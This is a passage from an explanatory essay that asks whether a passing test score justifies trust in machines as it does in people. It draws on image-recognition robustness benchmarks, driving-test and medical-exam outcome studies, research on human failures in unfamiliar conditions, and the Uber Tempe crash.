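The best single model, a large one called EVA, scored 67.5 percent overall. The highest human scores on each distortion average 55.2 percent, and the average person scored 47.0. GPT-4o scored 54.1 percent, Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2 and ResNet-50 19.9. Each student saw 300 images for each of two distortions, so a person's score on one distortion has a margin of error of five or six points. The best person and the best model are too close to separate on the first three rows, but the models are clearly ahead on the other three.

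A few years earlier, people had done far better than models on similar tests. But the students also found the LAION-C images very hard. Failing to recognise a chair under a thousand overlapping shapes is not brittleness if competent people fail too, so LAION-C is better evidence about handling new distortions in general than about the failures that surprise people.

Some of the models' wins may also depend on shortcuts. The stickers hide between 66 and 92 percent of the object on average, and Li and colleagues suggest that some models use the background that is still visible. If so, a model might correctly label a covered boat because it detected water, the same kind of shortcut as the cow-on-grass rule. Such a model would beat people on this test but could fail if the boat were on a trailer.

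### Has scale cured brittleness?

Training on far more data may have largely eliminated brittleness. Or models may be as brittle as before in unfamiliar conditions, but fewer conditions are now unfamiliar to them. Researchers have tested both explanations of these results most directly on CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned images from the web.

CLIP is unusually good at recognising sketches of objects. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether this was because it had seen very similar sketches in training. They removed 8.3 million training images that were closer to the test sketches than anything in ImageNet, then retrained the model. Its accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2 to 44.8 percent, while a model trained on ImageNet with the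 same accuracy on ordinary images would be expected to score about 14 percent. Near-copies of the test images therefore seemed to explain little of CLIP's advantage.

But *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, estimated that at least 11 million drawings, paintings and similar images had survived a removal of this kind. The team trained one version of CLIP on 57 million images that were almost all ordinary photographs, and another on 57 million random web images. On drawings and similar images, the version trained on photographs scored 17.8 percent and the other scored 39.6 percent. On photographs, the first version did slightly better, with 39.7 percent against 37.0 percent. The relative gap on drawings stayed about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so there was no sign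 that more photographs alone would close it.

For drawings, the second reading fits the evidence much better, but it cannot explain everything. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that a model trained on more photographs needed fewer drawings to reach a given accuracy on drawings, so it had learned something useful for both. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that training CLIP on several styles of image helped it with a style missing from its training. The results on LAION-C also suggest some real generalisation, unless its distortions are more common on the web than Li and colleagues believed.

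Familiarity still matters for the strongest models on LAION-C. Li and colleagues took a large web-trained model and trained it further on about 336,000 images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2 to 80.6 percent on mosaics and from 51.2 to 93.6 percent on vertical lines. The distorted images had always contained enough information for these higher scores, but the model could not use it until the distortions were familiar. *The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs* (2025) found a similar contrast in models that handle both images and text. Blur and noise barely affected these models, but visual illusions had a larger effect. Bigger models were not always more robust. Google's Gemma with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was more brittle than the version with 4 billion.

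*DistortBench* (2026) tested whether 18 models could name the distortion in an image, rather than the object. The best model scored 61.9 percent. A majority vote of human judges scored 65.7 percent, but they judged so few images that the true figure could be anywhere from 59 to 72. The best model was therefore about as good as people at recognising many kinds of distortion, but this does not show that it can recognise objects despite the distortion. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reviews evidence that these models often answer from what they usually saw in training even when the image contradicts it, sometimes although the right visual information is present inside the model. Adding examples to the prompt can help, so part of the problem may be in how models use what they detect. If so, some brittleness could be reduced without more training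 data.

Even success in changed conditions can be hard to interpret. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) disturbed the camera images of six robot-control models across 40 object-handling tasks. A robot that still succeeds may be robust to the disturbance, or it may be reaching for where the object usually was during training. Only the first kind of success would carry over to a kitchen where the cups are in a different cupboard.

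The best model still got a third of LAION-C wrong, and training on the distortions helped a lot, so "cured" is too strong for this evidence. But familiarity doesn't explain everything, because models do carry over some of what they learn to new styles and distortions. To tell whether a condition is new to a model, a tester needs to know what was in its training data, which may be impossible if the developer keeps the data private. The answer can also change over time. LAION-C has been public since 2025, so a high score from a newer model could mean that its developers had made it more robust, or that it had already trained on pictures of the six distortions.

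## What a human licence is evidence of

Passing a road test is evidence about how a new driver will handle ice mainly because it puts the driver in a group with the millions of people who passed before. Many of them later drove on ice, in fog and through unfamiliar cities. Police and insurers recorded a good share of what went wrong, so a licensing office could look up how they did.

This kind of reasoning uses a reference class, a group of past cases whose average serves as the forecast for a new one. Everyone belongs to many groups, and the forecast depends on which one we pick. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, linked the records of people under 25 who first took Ohio's road test in 2018 to later police reports of crashes. In their first year with a licence, these drivers had 143 crashes per 1,000 people.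 The rate was 130 for those licensed at 16 and 180 for those licensed at 18. It was 98 for the best-off tenth of neighbourhoods, judged by income and education, and 176 for the worst-off tenth.

The forecast for an 18-year-old from a well-off neighbourhood therefore varies quite a lot depending on which group we place them in. Still, the highest forecast is less than twice the lowest, so choosing the wrong group causes a limited error. Machines with equal test scores can differ much more. Among the tissue-slide models in the last section that were 95 percent accurate at familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from chance to 95 percent. The comparison is loose, because the Ohio figures are averages over thousands of people, and individual drivers differ more than those averages do. But it suggests why a pass alone might be enough evidence for a person but not for a machine.

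### The same pass, two forecasts

Suppose that past drivers who passed the road test handle a certain new condition, such as fresh snow, 95 percent of the time (an invented figure). If we know nothing else about a new driver who has passed, our forecast is also 95 percent.

Now a new machine passes the same test. Suppose there are only two kinds of machine. Broad machines carry their skill over as people do, and handle any new condition 95 percent of the time. Narrow machines rely on shortcuts and handle it 30 percent of the time. Both always pass the road test. If the machine is equally likely to be broad or narrow, the forecast is

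0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 30% = 62.5%

The driver and the machine got the same results, so the 32.5-point gap comes entirely from what we knew before either took the test.

More evidence changes the forecast through Bayes' rule, which weighs each possibility by how well it predicted what happened. After one success in a new condition,

P(broad | success) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.76

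Repeating the original road test, even a hundred times, does not change the odds that a machine is broad rather than narrow, because both kinds pass it every time.

| What we have seen | Chance that the machine is broad | Forecast for the next new condition |
|---|---|---|
| The road test, any number of times | 50% | 62.5% |
| One new condition, handled | 76% | 79% |
| One new condition, failed | 7% | 34% |
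| Five new conditions, four handled | 88% | 87% |
| Five new conditions, all handled | 99.7% | 94.8% |

After five successes, the forecast for the machine is practically the same as for the person. The human advantage in this example comes from prior knowledge, and a handful of the right tests can remove it. If broad machines handled new conditions 99 percent of the time, five successes would reverse the advantage, putting the machine's forecast at nearly 99 percent, above the person's.

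The choice of tests matters more than the starting probability. Even a sceptic who gives the machine only a 1 percent chance of being broad would have to raise that to 76 percent after five successes. But the five conditions must be distinct, since five drives down the same snowy street are little better evidence than one, and they must be new to the machine. If its developer trained it on all five, a narrow machine would pass too, and the successes would be as uninformative as another road test. A test that nearly everyone passes has a similar weakness. According to Fortune, Henry Liu said that a basic competency test should be "small cake" for companies confident enough to deploy their vehicles at scale. If so, a pass would be weak evidence, although a failure would be alarming.

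The example's most generous assumption is that there are only two kinds of machine. Under that assumption, success in fog is evidence that a machine will cope with snow. A real machine might handle fog, flooding and roadworks and still be hopeless in snow, because its training covered only the first three. We assume that such abilities go together in people, and only evidence about people can justify that assumption.

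### Performance and competence

Broad and narrow machines do equally well on the road test but differ in the knowledge behind their results. Psychologists call what a system does its performance and the underlying knowledge its competence, a distinction that comes from Noam Chomsky's linguistics. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake, despite knowing that the past tense is "swam".

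So we can't tell whether two subjects have the same competence just by comparing their performance. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in puppet shows they stare longer at objects that float without support. Firestone concludes that babies know objects fall but have poor control of their hands. In other cases, a difference in performance does reflect a difference in competence. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, which might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract. But when researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language, it learned some words and short phrases and never the grammar. Firestone wants researchers who compare people and machines to remove such obstacles before drawing conclusions from a failure.

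Whether a car fails in snow because it has learned the wrong rule or because snow has covered its camera matters for predicting where else it will fail, though it makes no difference to a passenger. A covered camera suggests the car will also have trouble wherever there is dirt or spray, whereas a wrong rule could cause trouble on a clear day.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses "competence" more broadly, for everything we would expect of a person who can do a given task. *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* quotes a 2017 passage in which he argues that people who hear of a machine performing a task credit it with the general competence that a person performing the task would have. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) describes a program that correctly labelled a photo as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person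 who can do that can also point to the baby and work out where to hold a bottle, but the program could do neither. Image models have since learned to locate objects, but in 2015 anyone who inferred from the label that the program could find the baby would have been wrong.

Brooks assumes that the same inference works for people, which may be too generous. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner complains that researchers examine machines' scores sceptically but seldom do the same for the human abilities they compare them with. Buckner calls judging other minds against an inflated picture of our own "anthropofabulation". Researchers can check Brooks's assumption in driving and medicine by comparing people's test results with what they did afterwards.

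### How well road tests predict crashes

A single road test is a rough measure of a candidate. Baughan and Sexton (2001), in *Driving Tests*, had 366 British candidates take the test twice within a few days. Neither the candidate nor the second examiner knew the first result. Only 64 percent of candidates got the same result both times. Of the 137 who passed the first test, 57 failed the second. Unrelated results with the same pass rates would have agreed about 52 percent of the time.

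The examiners probably did not cause the inconsistent results, since two examiners in the same car nearly always agree. Baughan and Sexton think that many candidates take the test when they are only just good enough to pass on a good day. They illustrate this with a simple model in which serious faults happen at random and one is enough to fail. A candidate who averages one serious fault per test will make none with probability e⁻¹, or about 37 percent. The chance of getting the same result twice is then 0.37² + 0.63², or about 53 percent.

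Baughan and Sexton also compared the test records of 29,559 new drivers with the accidents they reported in their first six months. Men who passed with many minor faults had no more accidents than men who passed with few, and among women the link was weak. But faults did predict accidents once the researchers adjusted for age, mileage and driving in the dark. People with many faults drove less, and less often at night, which kept their accident numbers down.

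Licensed drivers owe part of their good record to avoiding conditions they find difficult, which complicates the reference-class argument. Avoiding those conditions makes them safer, but it also makes their record weaker evidence of how well they would handle them. The same is true of driverless cars when their operator keeps them off icy roads.

Repeated failure is a clearer warning sign. In Ohio, Walshe and colleagues found that each additional failed attempt before getting a licence was associated with 11 percent more crashes in the first two months and 8 percent more over the first year. Drivers' scores on the test they finally passed mattered less. Each extra error point was associated with about 1 percent more crashes in the first two months and less than half a percent more over the year, although these differences can add up because a driver can pass with up to 25 points. In New South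 Wales, *Attempts at the practical on-road driving test and the hazard perception test* (2011) followed 20,822 drivers aged 17 to 24. Those who had failed the road test at least four times had 1.79 times the crash risk of those who passed first time (95 percent confidence interval 1.20 to 2.65).

Tests of whether drivers notice danger are short, but they predict crashes somewhat. In New South Wales, drivers who had failed a hazard perception test at least twice had 1.83 times the crash risk of those who passed it first time. *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash* (Horswill, Hill and Wetton) reports that Queensland drivers who scored below a pass mark were 25 percent more likely to crash while driving in the following year (confidence interval 6 to 48 percent), after adjusting for how much they drove. Ohio also tried a driving simulator at the licensing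 office. *Driving Skills at Licensure and Time to First Crash* (2023), which covers 16,914 young drivers, reports that those with no issues in the simulator had a crash risk 10 percent below average, while those with major issues and dangerous behaviour had a risk 11 percent above average.

These differences are modest, but they only compare people who eventually got a licence. People who never pass don't drive legally, so researchers can't see how they would have driven, and the true difference between passing and failing may be larger. Baughan and Sexton also argue that the test improves safety mainly by making people practise. Britain didn't require learners to take a set number of lessons, so it was fear of failing that kept them practising. A test could therefore make the roads safer even if it distinguished very poorly between the candidates who took it.

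For people who pass, a driver's exact score adds little to a crash forecast based on the group's average. The studies also count crashes in all conditions together, so none of them shows whether someone who drove well on the test in dry weather also drives well on ice.

### How well medical examinations predict deaths

Medicine is a harder test of transfer, because a doctor answers exam questions on paper and then treats patients on a ward. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors in the United States through 455,120 hospital stays by older patients. They adjusted for differences between hospitals and patients. Patients whose doctor had scored in the top quarter on the certification exam were 8.0 percent less likely to die within seven days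 than those whose doctor had scored in the bottom quarter (95 percent interval 3.1 to 13.0). Since 3.5 percent of all patients died within seven days, this amounts to about three fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. Readmissions within seven days were also 9.3 percent lower. By 30 days the difference in deaths had shrunk to 3.5 percent, and there was no clear difference in readmissions.

The doctors' training programmes had also rated them after watching them at work. These ratings predicted none of the outcomes. Patients of highly rated doctors were 2.7 percent more likely to die within seven days than patients of poorly rated ones, but the interval runs from 5.2 percent less likely to 10.6 percent more likely, so there may be no difference. Here a standard exam was a better guide than the judgement of experienced colleagues, which casts some doubt on the idea that we trust people because we are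 good at judging them. However, supervisors may be reluctant to give low ratings, in which case they knew more than they wrote down.

Scores on the exams that American doctors take to get their licence show a smaller effect in the same direction. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) studied 1,744 doctors in Pennsylvania and 150,907 of their patients who had one of five common conditions, such as pneumonia or stroke. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6 percent lower odds of the patient dying in hospital (interval 1 to 11 percent). Differences between doctors accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in the likelihood of death, and differences between hospitals for about 12 percent. An earlier analysis by Norcini and colleagues found almost the same effect, but it used the same data, so it is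 not independent support.

Neither study randomly assigned patients to doctors, and high scorers may differ from low scorers in other ways. The researchers also have a stake in the exams. Gray works for the American Board of Internal Medicine, which runs the certification exam, according to ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024). Abulela and colleagues did their work within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which holds the licensing exam data.

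Even so, these results suggest that what an exam measures carries over to the ward to some degree. They don't show how the doctors coped with anything unfamiliar, since they had all spent years treating such patients before they qualified.

### Brains, upbringing or track record

Experience with earlier drivers could justify trusting a new one because people have similar brains, because they grow up in similar ways, or simply because the earlier drivers did well.

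A track record can justify a forecast without a theory of why it holds. The 95 percent in the invented example would support a forecast just as well if nobody knew anything about brains. Likewise, the 50 copies of one image-recognition network were a fair guide to each other's accuracy on pixelated photos, whatever each had learned.

Similar brains are not enough. A twelve-year-old's brain is also similar to a licensed driver's, and those 50 copies shared a design and all their training data but often gave different answers for particular photos. Firestone points out that the same insect can frighten one person and fascinate another even when their brains are not deeply different.

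Upbringing looks like more promising evidence of how a driver will handle new conditions. By 16, most people have slipped on ice on foot and sat in a car in heavy rain. Brooks argues that drivers deal with tornadoes, tumbleweed or loose sheets of styrofoam using general abilities they did not learn from driving. Training seems to matter as well. Ohio required learners under 18, but not adults, to take 24 hours of lessons, drive for eight hours with a professional and practise for another 50. Being older did not make up for whatever people who got their licence at 18 lacked. After adjusting for neighbourhood and test history, Walshe and colleagues found that those who got it at 16 had 27 percent fewer crashes in the first two months than those who got it at 18, and 19 percent fewer over the year.

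Training may not be the whole explanation, because the researchers had no data on mileage and the law also restricted when the younger drivers could drive. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* describes a planned trial that should help to settle this. It would randomly assign 999 learners in Pennsylvania to professional driving lessons, online hazard training or an unrelated safety course, and compare their crashes.

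For conditions that many drivers have already met, the track record is enough, and machines can build up one of their own. Where there is no record, such as when a driver meets something that hardly anyone has met before, the main reason to expect a stranger to cope is that people have similar brains and upbringings. Studies of licences provide the least evidence about these cases, and people do sometimes fail badly in new conditions.

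### Is every software version a new driver?

Someone might object that a machine can never build up a useful record, because its developer keeps replacing it. Fortune reported that Sivak and Schoettle thought a driverless car could overcome its difficulties only through a software upgrade. The upgraded car that passes a test would then be a different driver from the one that failed, and next month's version would be different again. On this view, an old version's record is not about the new version.

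The same could be said of a new driver, though, since any forecast about them rests entirely on how other people have driven. In both cases, the forecast's reliability depends on how similar the old and new cases are. Successive versions of a driving system usually share most of their code and training data, and a developer can test the new version on every situation that the old one got wrong, which no examiner can do with a teenager. And because all the cars in a fleet may run the same version, that version can accumulate more driving in a week than a person does in a lifetime.

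In the invented example, suppose that a machine has handled five new conditions, so that the chance of its being broad is 99.7 percent. Its developer then releases an update. Say there is a 90 percent chance that the machine is still of the same kind, and a 10 percent chance that the update has in effect produced a new machine, equally likely to be broad or narrow. The chance that the updated machine is broad is

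0.9 × 99.7% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 94.7%

Two successes in further new conditions would bring it back to 99.4 percent. If the versions had nothing in common, it would have fallen to 50 percent, and the testing would have to start again.

How much of the record still applies after a real update depends on what changed. Correcting a map is very different from retraining the whole model. Even a small change in training can matter, as the disagreements among the 50 copies show. A new version could have the same crash rate as the old one but fail at a junction that the old one handled every day. Rerunning stored situations would catch this only if they included that junction. If developers adjust the new version until it passes all the stored situations, those situations are no longer a fresh test.

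## How people fail in unfamiliar conditions

The record of past drivers is a good guide to how a new driver will do on ice only if people's skill carries over from familiar conditions to unfamiliar ones, and often it carries over only in part. Someone who trusts people more than machines could accept this but reply that people get worse in ways we already know about, and usually gradually, so others can allow for it. Studies of novice drivers, people searching for rare objects, radiologists and airline pilots give more support to the claim that people get worse in known ways than to the claim that they do so gradually.

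### Driving without a supervisor

A teenager with a new licence no longer needs an adult in the passenger seat. NIH's *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver’s license* (2018) describes a study that used cameras and software in cars to record 90 Virginia teenagers from their time as learners through their first year of driving alone. It also recorded 131 parents in the same cars on similar roads. As learners, the teenagers had crashes and near-crashes about as often as the parents. In the first three months after getting a licence, their rate of crashes and near-crashes was eight times what it had been in the three months before, and they braked suddenly, accelerated rapidly or turned hard four times as often.

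From the learners' record alone, anyone would have expected them to keep driving about as safely as their parents. Pnina Gershon, who led the study, suggests that teenagers cannot learn some skills while a parent is present. Spotting hazards early may be one of them. *HazAPP*, the plan for a trial of better parental teaching, cites research that over 45 percent of novice crashes come from failing to anticipate and respond to a hazard, while parents mostly teach handling and navigation.

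Crash rates then fall with experience. Foss, Martell and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Changes in Teenage Driver Crash Characteristics*, examined 256,975 crashes among 629,144 people in North Carolina who got their first unsupervised licence at 16 or 17. The crash rate in a driver's *x*th month was roughly proportional to *x*^−0.273, which is the usual shape of a learning curve. The rate therefore fell by about 17 percent each time the number of months doubled, for example from the sixth month to the twelfth. By the end of the third year, it was about 60 percent below its starting level.

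Crashes while turning left or pulling out of a driveway fell especially fast. Foss and colleagues were surprised that drivers who had all spent a year driving under supervision still had so much to learn about ordinary manoeuvres.

The Virginia study, by contrast, found no fall in crashes and near-crashes over the first year. The North Carolina curve implies a fall of about 39 percent between the first three months and the last three, which might not be detectable in a study of 90 teenagers. Near-crashes may also fall more slowly than crashes. In Ohio, Walshe and colleagues recorded 29.6 crashes per 1,000 new drivers in the first two months, about 30 percent more per month than over the rest of the year. In all three studies, the early months were no safer than the later ones, but the eightfold jump when drivers lose their supervisor is far larger than any change that follows it.

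### The first snow of the year

Most drivers in snowy places have driven in snow before, but not since the previous winter. *Effects of snowfalls on motor vehicle collisions, injuries, and fatalities* (Eisenberg and Warner, 2005) matched 1.4 million fatal crashes in 48 US states between 1975 and 2000 to daily weather records. It also used data on less serious crashes in 17 of those states in the 1990s. Compared with dry days, snowy days had 45 percent more crashes that only damaged property and 23 percent more that caused non-fatal injuries, but 7 percent fewer fatal crashes. In HealthDay's *First Snowfall Most Perilous for Drivers*, Eisenberg attributes the drop in fatal crashes to people driving much more slowly in snow and fewer of them going out.

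On the first snowy day of the year, the risk of death was 14 percent higher than on other snowy days (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 21), and for elderly drivers it was 34 percent higher (23 to 50). Combined with the 7 percent drop, this suggests that the first snowy day is about as deadly as a dry day or slightly deadlier.

These extra deaths may reflect heavier traffic in the first snow rather than worse driving. Eisenberg and Warner did not measure traffic, and Eisenberg told HealthDay that it might take a couple of snowfalls before people cut down on driving. Tom Maze and colleagues at Iowa State University found that snowy days reduced traffic on one rural motorway by 20 percent when the wind was light and visibility was good, and by 80 percent when the wind was strong and visibility was poor. If slightly fewer people stayed at home for the first snow than on other snowy days, that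 alone could account for a 14 percent difference.

Maze and colleagues think drivers relearn winter driving every year. Over ten winters in Iowa, crashes relative to snowfall peaked in November and dropped sharply in December. But Black and Mote (2015), in *Effects of winter precipitation on automobile collisions, injuries, and fatalities*, compared days with snow, sleet or freezing rain to similar dry periods in 13 US cities and found no significant extra risk in the first three such events of the year. Pooling three events could hide a problem limited to the first, and 13 cities have too few deaths to reveal a modest difference in death rates. Even so, the result makes a large, general loss of skill over the summer less likely.

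### Searching for rare things

Airport screeners and radiologists who read mammograms search for targets that appear in fewer than one bag or scan in a hundred, whereas laboratory experiments usually put a target in half the images. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues tested what happens when targets become rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, searchers missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

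When targets become rarer and nothing else changes, this is a label shift. A detector with fixed settings would still miss 7 percent of them, but people miss a larger share because they change their criteria.

Signal detection theory, the standard way to analyse such tasks, describes a searcher with two numbers. If *H* is the share of targets found and *F* is the share of empty images wrongly flagged, then

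*d′* = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*)

*c* = −½ [Φ⁻¹(*H*) + Φ⁻¹(*F*)]

Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well a searcher can tell images with targets from images without them. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence the searcher needs before reporting a target. A searcher who misses 7 percent of targets and wrongly flags 7 percent of empty images has a *d′* of 2.95 and a *c* of 0. If *c* rises to 0.95 and *d′* stays the same, the searcher misses 30 percent of targets but wrongly flags only 0.8 percent of empty images.

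When 1 percent of images contain a target, this change cuts the overall error rate from 7 percent to about 1 percent. That is sensible if all errors are equally bad, but dangerous in cancer screening, where a miss leaves a cancer undetected and a false alarm leads only to a second look.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications of how people search for rare targets (in 1 to 30 percent of images) and common ones (40 to 60 percent). When targets were rare, the criterion, meaning how much evidence people needed before reporting a target, was 1.80 standard deviations higher (95 percent interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity, the ability to tell images with a target from those without, showed no clear change. The criterion rose more when the drop in frequency was larger. Radiologists and security officers did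 not differ significantly from novices. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, since small studies reported larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

The direction of the change is therefore well established for visual search, but it depends on the feedback searchers get. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people were told after every image whether they had been right, which working screeners seldom are. They also describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without such feedback. As one category became rarer, people included more borderline items in it, which is the reverse of the low-prevalence effect. To predict which way a person will err, we need to know what feedback they get as well as how the frequency has changed.

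The causes are less clear. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that misses dropped readily when searchers could correct an answer, which suggests that some misses are hasty responses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most misses to mind wandering. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, also from 2026, describes the effect as stubborn despite many attempts to reduce it.

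People miss far more targets when the targets are extremely rare. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) analysed searches for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found these items 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time. Detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each halving of the frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points. Someone who knew how rare an item was could have forecast accurately how often players would miss it, and for the rarest items would have forecast that players would miss most of them.

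### The gorilla in the lung scan

Searchers in those experiments at least knew what they were looking for. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* describes an experiment in which Drew and colleagues (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for suspicious lumps in lung scans and, without telling them, put a picture of a gorilla into a handful of the slides. Only four noticed it. With so few participants, the true share of radiologists who would notice could be anywhere from about 5 to 37 percent. None of the novices who took the test noticed the gorilla, so expertise may have helped a little, but the same article argues that expertise can also make people more likely to overlook the unexpected.

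Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, a failure to notice something visible while concentrating on something else. A more relevant test uses something a radiologist ought to report, since missing a gorilla is not a medical error and a program that detects lung lumps would not report one either. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, found five papers on the problem in radiology, some of which used clinically important findings such as a large breast mass.

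The result still counts against Koopman's claim that people do remarkably well when something completely unexpected happens, because people have to notice something before they can improvise a response. It also does not fit the idea that human performance declines gradually. The radiologists were doing a task they knew well, and most of them completely missed the one unfamiliar object, the gorilla.

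### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fell from its cruising height of 35,000 feet into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, traces the crash to a brief loss of reliable speed readings. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a back-up mode called alternate law.

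The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier, so two copilots had to take over. The one at the controls destabilised the flight path, and the other was slow to notice. Neither connected the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it. They did not recognise that the aircraft was close to a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. When the captain returned, a minute and a half after the readings failed, the aircraft was already stalling. The crew never diagnosed the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the first bad reading.

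Each of these errors is easy to understand afterwards, but predicting that pilots might be startled or confused is much less useful than predicting that they would fail to recognise a stall for several minutes. Some of BEA's 41 safety recommendations concerned pilot training and flight simulators, which suggests that BEA saw the crew's preparation as part of the problem. The automation also contributed to the failure. It flew the aircraft until its speed readings disagreed, then stopped, leaving two pilots with a harder task than the one it had been doing.

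This was a single accident, and investigators chose it because it ended badly. It shows that trained and licensed pilots can fail abruptly, but not how often they do. To estimate that, we would need to know how many other crews lost their speed readings and flew on safely. BEA examined other cases of unreliable speed readings in cruise on the A330 and the similar A340, and cases like these are the right reference class for a forecast.

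### Do people fail predictably and by degrees?

The claim that people fail in known directions holds up fairly well. New drivers crash more in their early months, and people who search for targets and get feedback demand more evidence before reporting one when targets become rare. Both findings come from many people in several places, so an employer or licensing office can plan for them.

However, much of this knowledge comes from measurement rather than everyday familiarity with people. Few of us would guess that snowy days have fewer fatal crashes than dry ones, or that 20 of 24 radiologists would overlook a gorilla. Premise 2, that our knowledge of other people justifies trust in new conditions, therefore depends partly on how much research exists on people. Researchers can measure machines in the same way, and in the image-recognition studies a model's accuracy before a shift often predicted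 its accuracy after it.

The claim that people's performance declines gradually is weaker. The North Carolina learning curve and the link between criterion and frequency both support it. The results for ultra-rare items also fit a smooth curve, but people miss nearly three-quarters of the targets at the end of it, which would be a serious problem in airport screening. The gorilla study, Air France 447 and the eightfold jump among new drivers all count against the claim. A smooth average can also hide sudden failures by individuals. An insurer with thousands of customers can use the finding that crash rates fall by 17 percent with each doubling of experience, but a passenger can't use it to predict whether a particular teenager will crash on a given night.

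The snow studies offer better support for trusting people, because drivers in snow seem to make up for some of their lost skill. Deaths fall while minor crashes rise, probably because people drive more slowly and make fewer trips. Teenagers may do something similar, since the NIH study found that they drove less riskily at night and on wet roads than in daylight and on dry ones. Such caution works when people can see the danger and have a safe way to respond. A driver in snow can slow down or stay at home, but the crew of Air France 447 had to keep flying, and a baggage screener doesn't know which bag needs extra care.

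In these studies, unfamiliar conditions also coincide with other changes. A teenager who starts driving alone is inexperienced as well as unsupervised, and the first snow changes who is on the road as well as how they drive. A more direct test would follow experienced drivers who move to a snowier region, or doctors who change hospitals, and compare their errors before and after the move with those of peers who stayed.

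## Automated driving failures in unusual situations

Accident and recall reports on automated cars often show which of three main steps went wrong. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects and their positions. Prediction forecasts where each object will go. Planning then chooses a path for the car, which involves ranking some risks above others. Newer systems may combine these steps in one network, but the distinction still helps predict the conditions in which a car will fail again. A car that misses traffic cones at night will probably have trouble at other badly lit roadworks, whereas a car that detects cones but ranks another hazard above them could drive through them even in daylight.

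These reports describe only failures, so they are evidence of how automated cars go wrong and not of how often.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's output in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph, which left more than enough time to stop.

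The software first classified her as a vehicle and then as an unknown object. It switched between those two labels several times before changing to a bicycle. The switching disrupted its forecasts of her path, because working out which way something is moving takes at least two positions:

velocity = (*x*₂ − *x*₁) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions and, with only one position to use, treated her as standing still. When a label lasted long enough for the software to record several new positions, it forecast that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. Neither forecast put her in the car's path. Uber's design also did not allow for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing, though people do this every day.

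Only 1.2 seconds before the impact did the software forecast that she would be fully in the car's path. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs

*v*² / 2*a* = 20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres

to stop, and the car had about 24 metres left. Immediate hard braking would therefore not have prevented the collision, but it could have cut the speed of impact to about 18 mph. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response, to keep the car from braking for false alarms. The system also did not brake hard if doing so could only soften a crash. The car hit her at about 39 mph.

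The NTSB named the safety operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. She was looking at her phone, and the NTSB found that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been watching the road. Distraction is a familiar human failure, and a company that pays people to watch a car drive itself should expect it. The car's failure would have been much harder to predict. It detected a woman for more than five seconds but repeatedly discarded the evidence of which way she was walking.

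### The Cruise car that drove on

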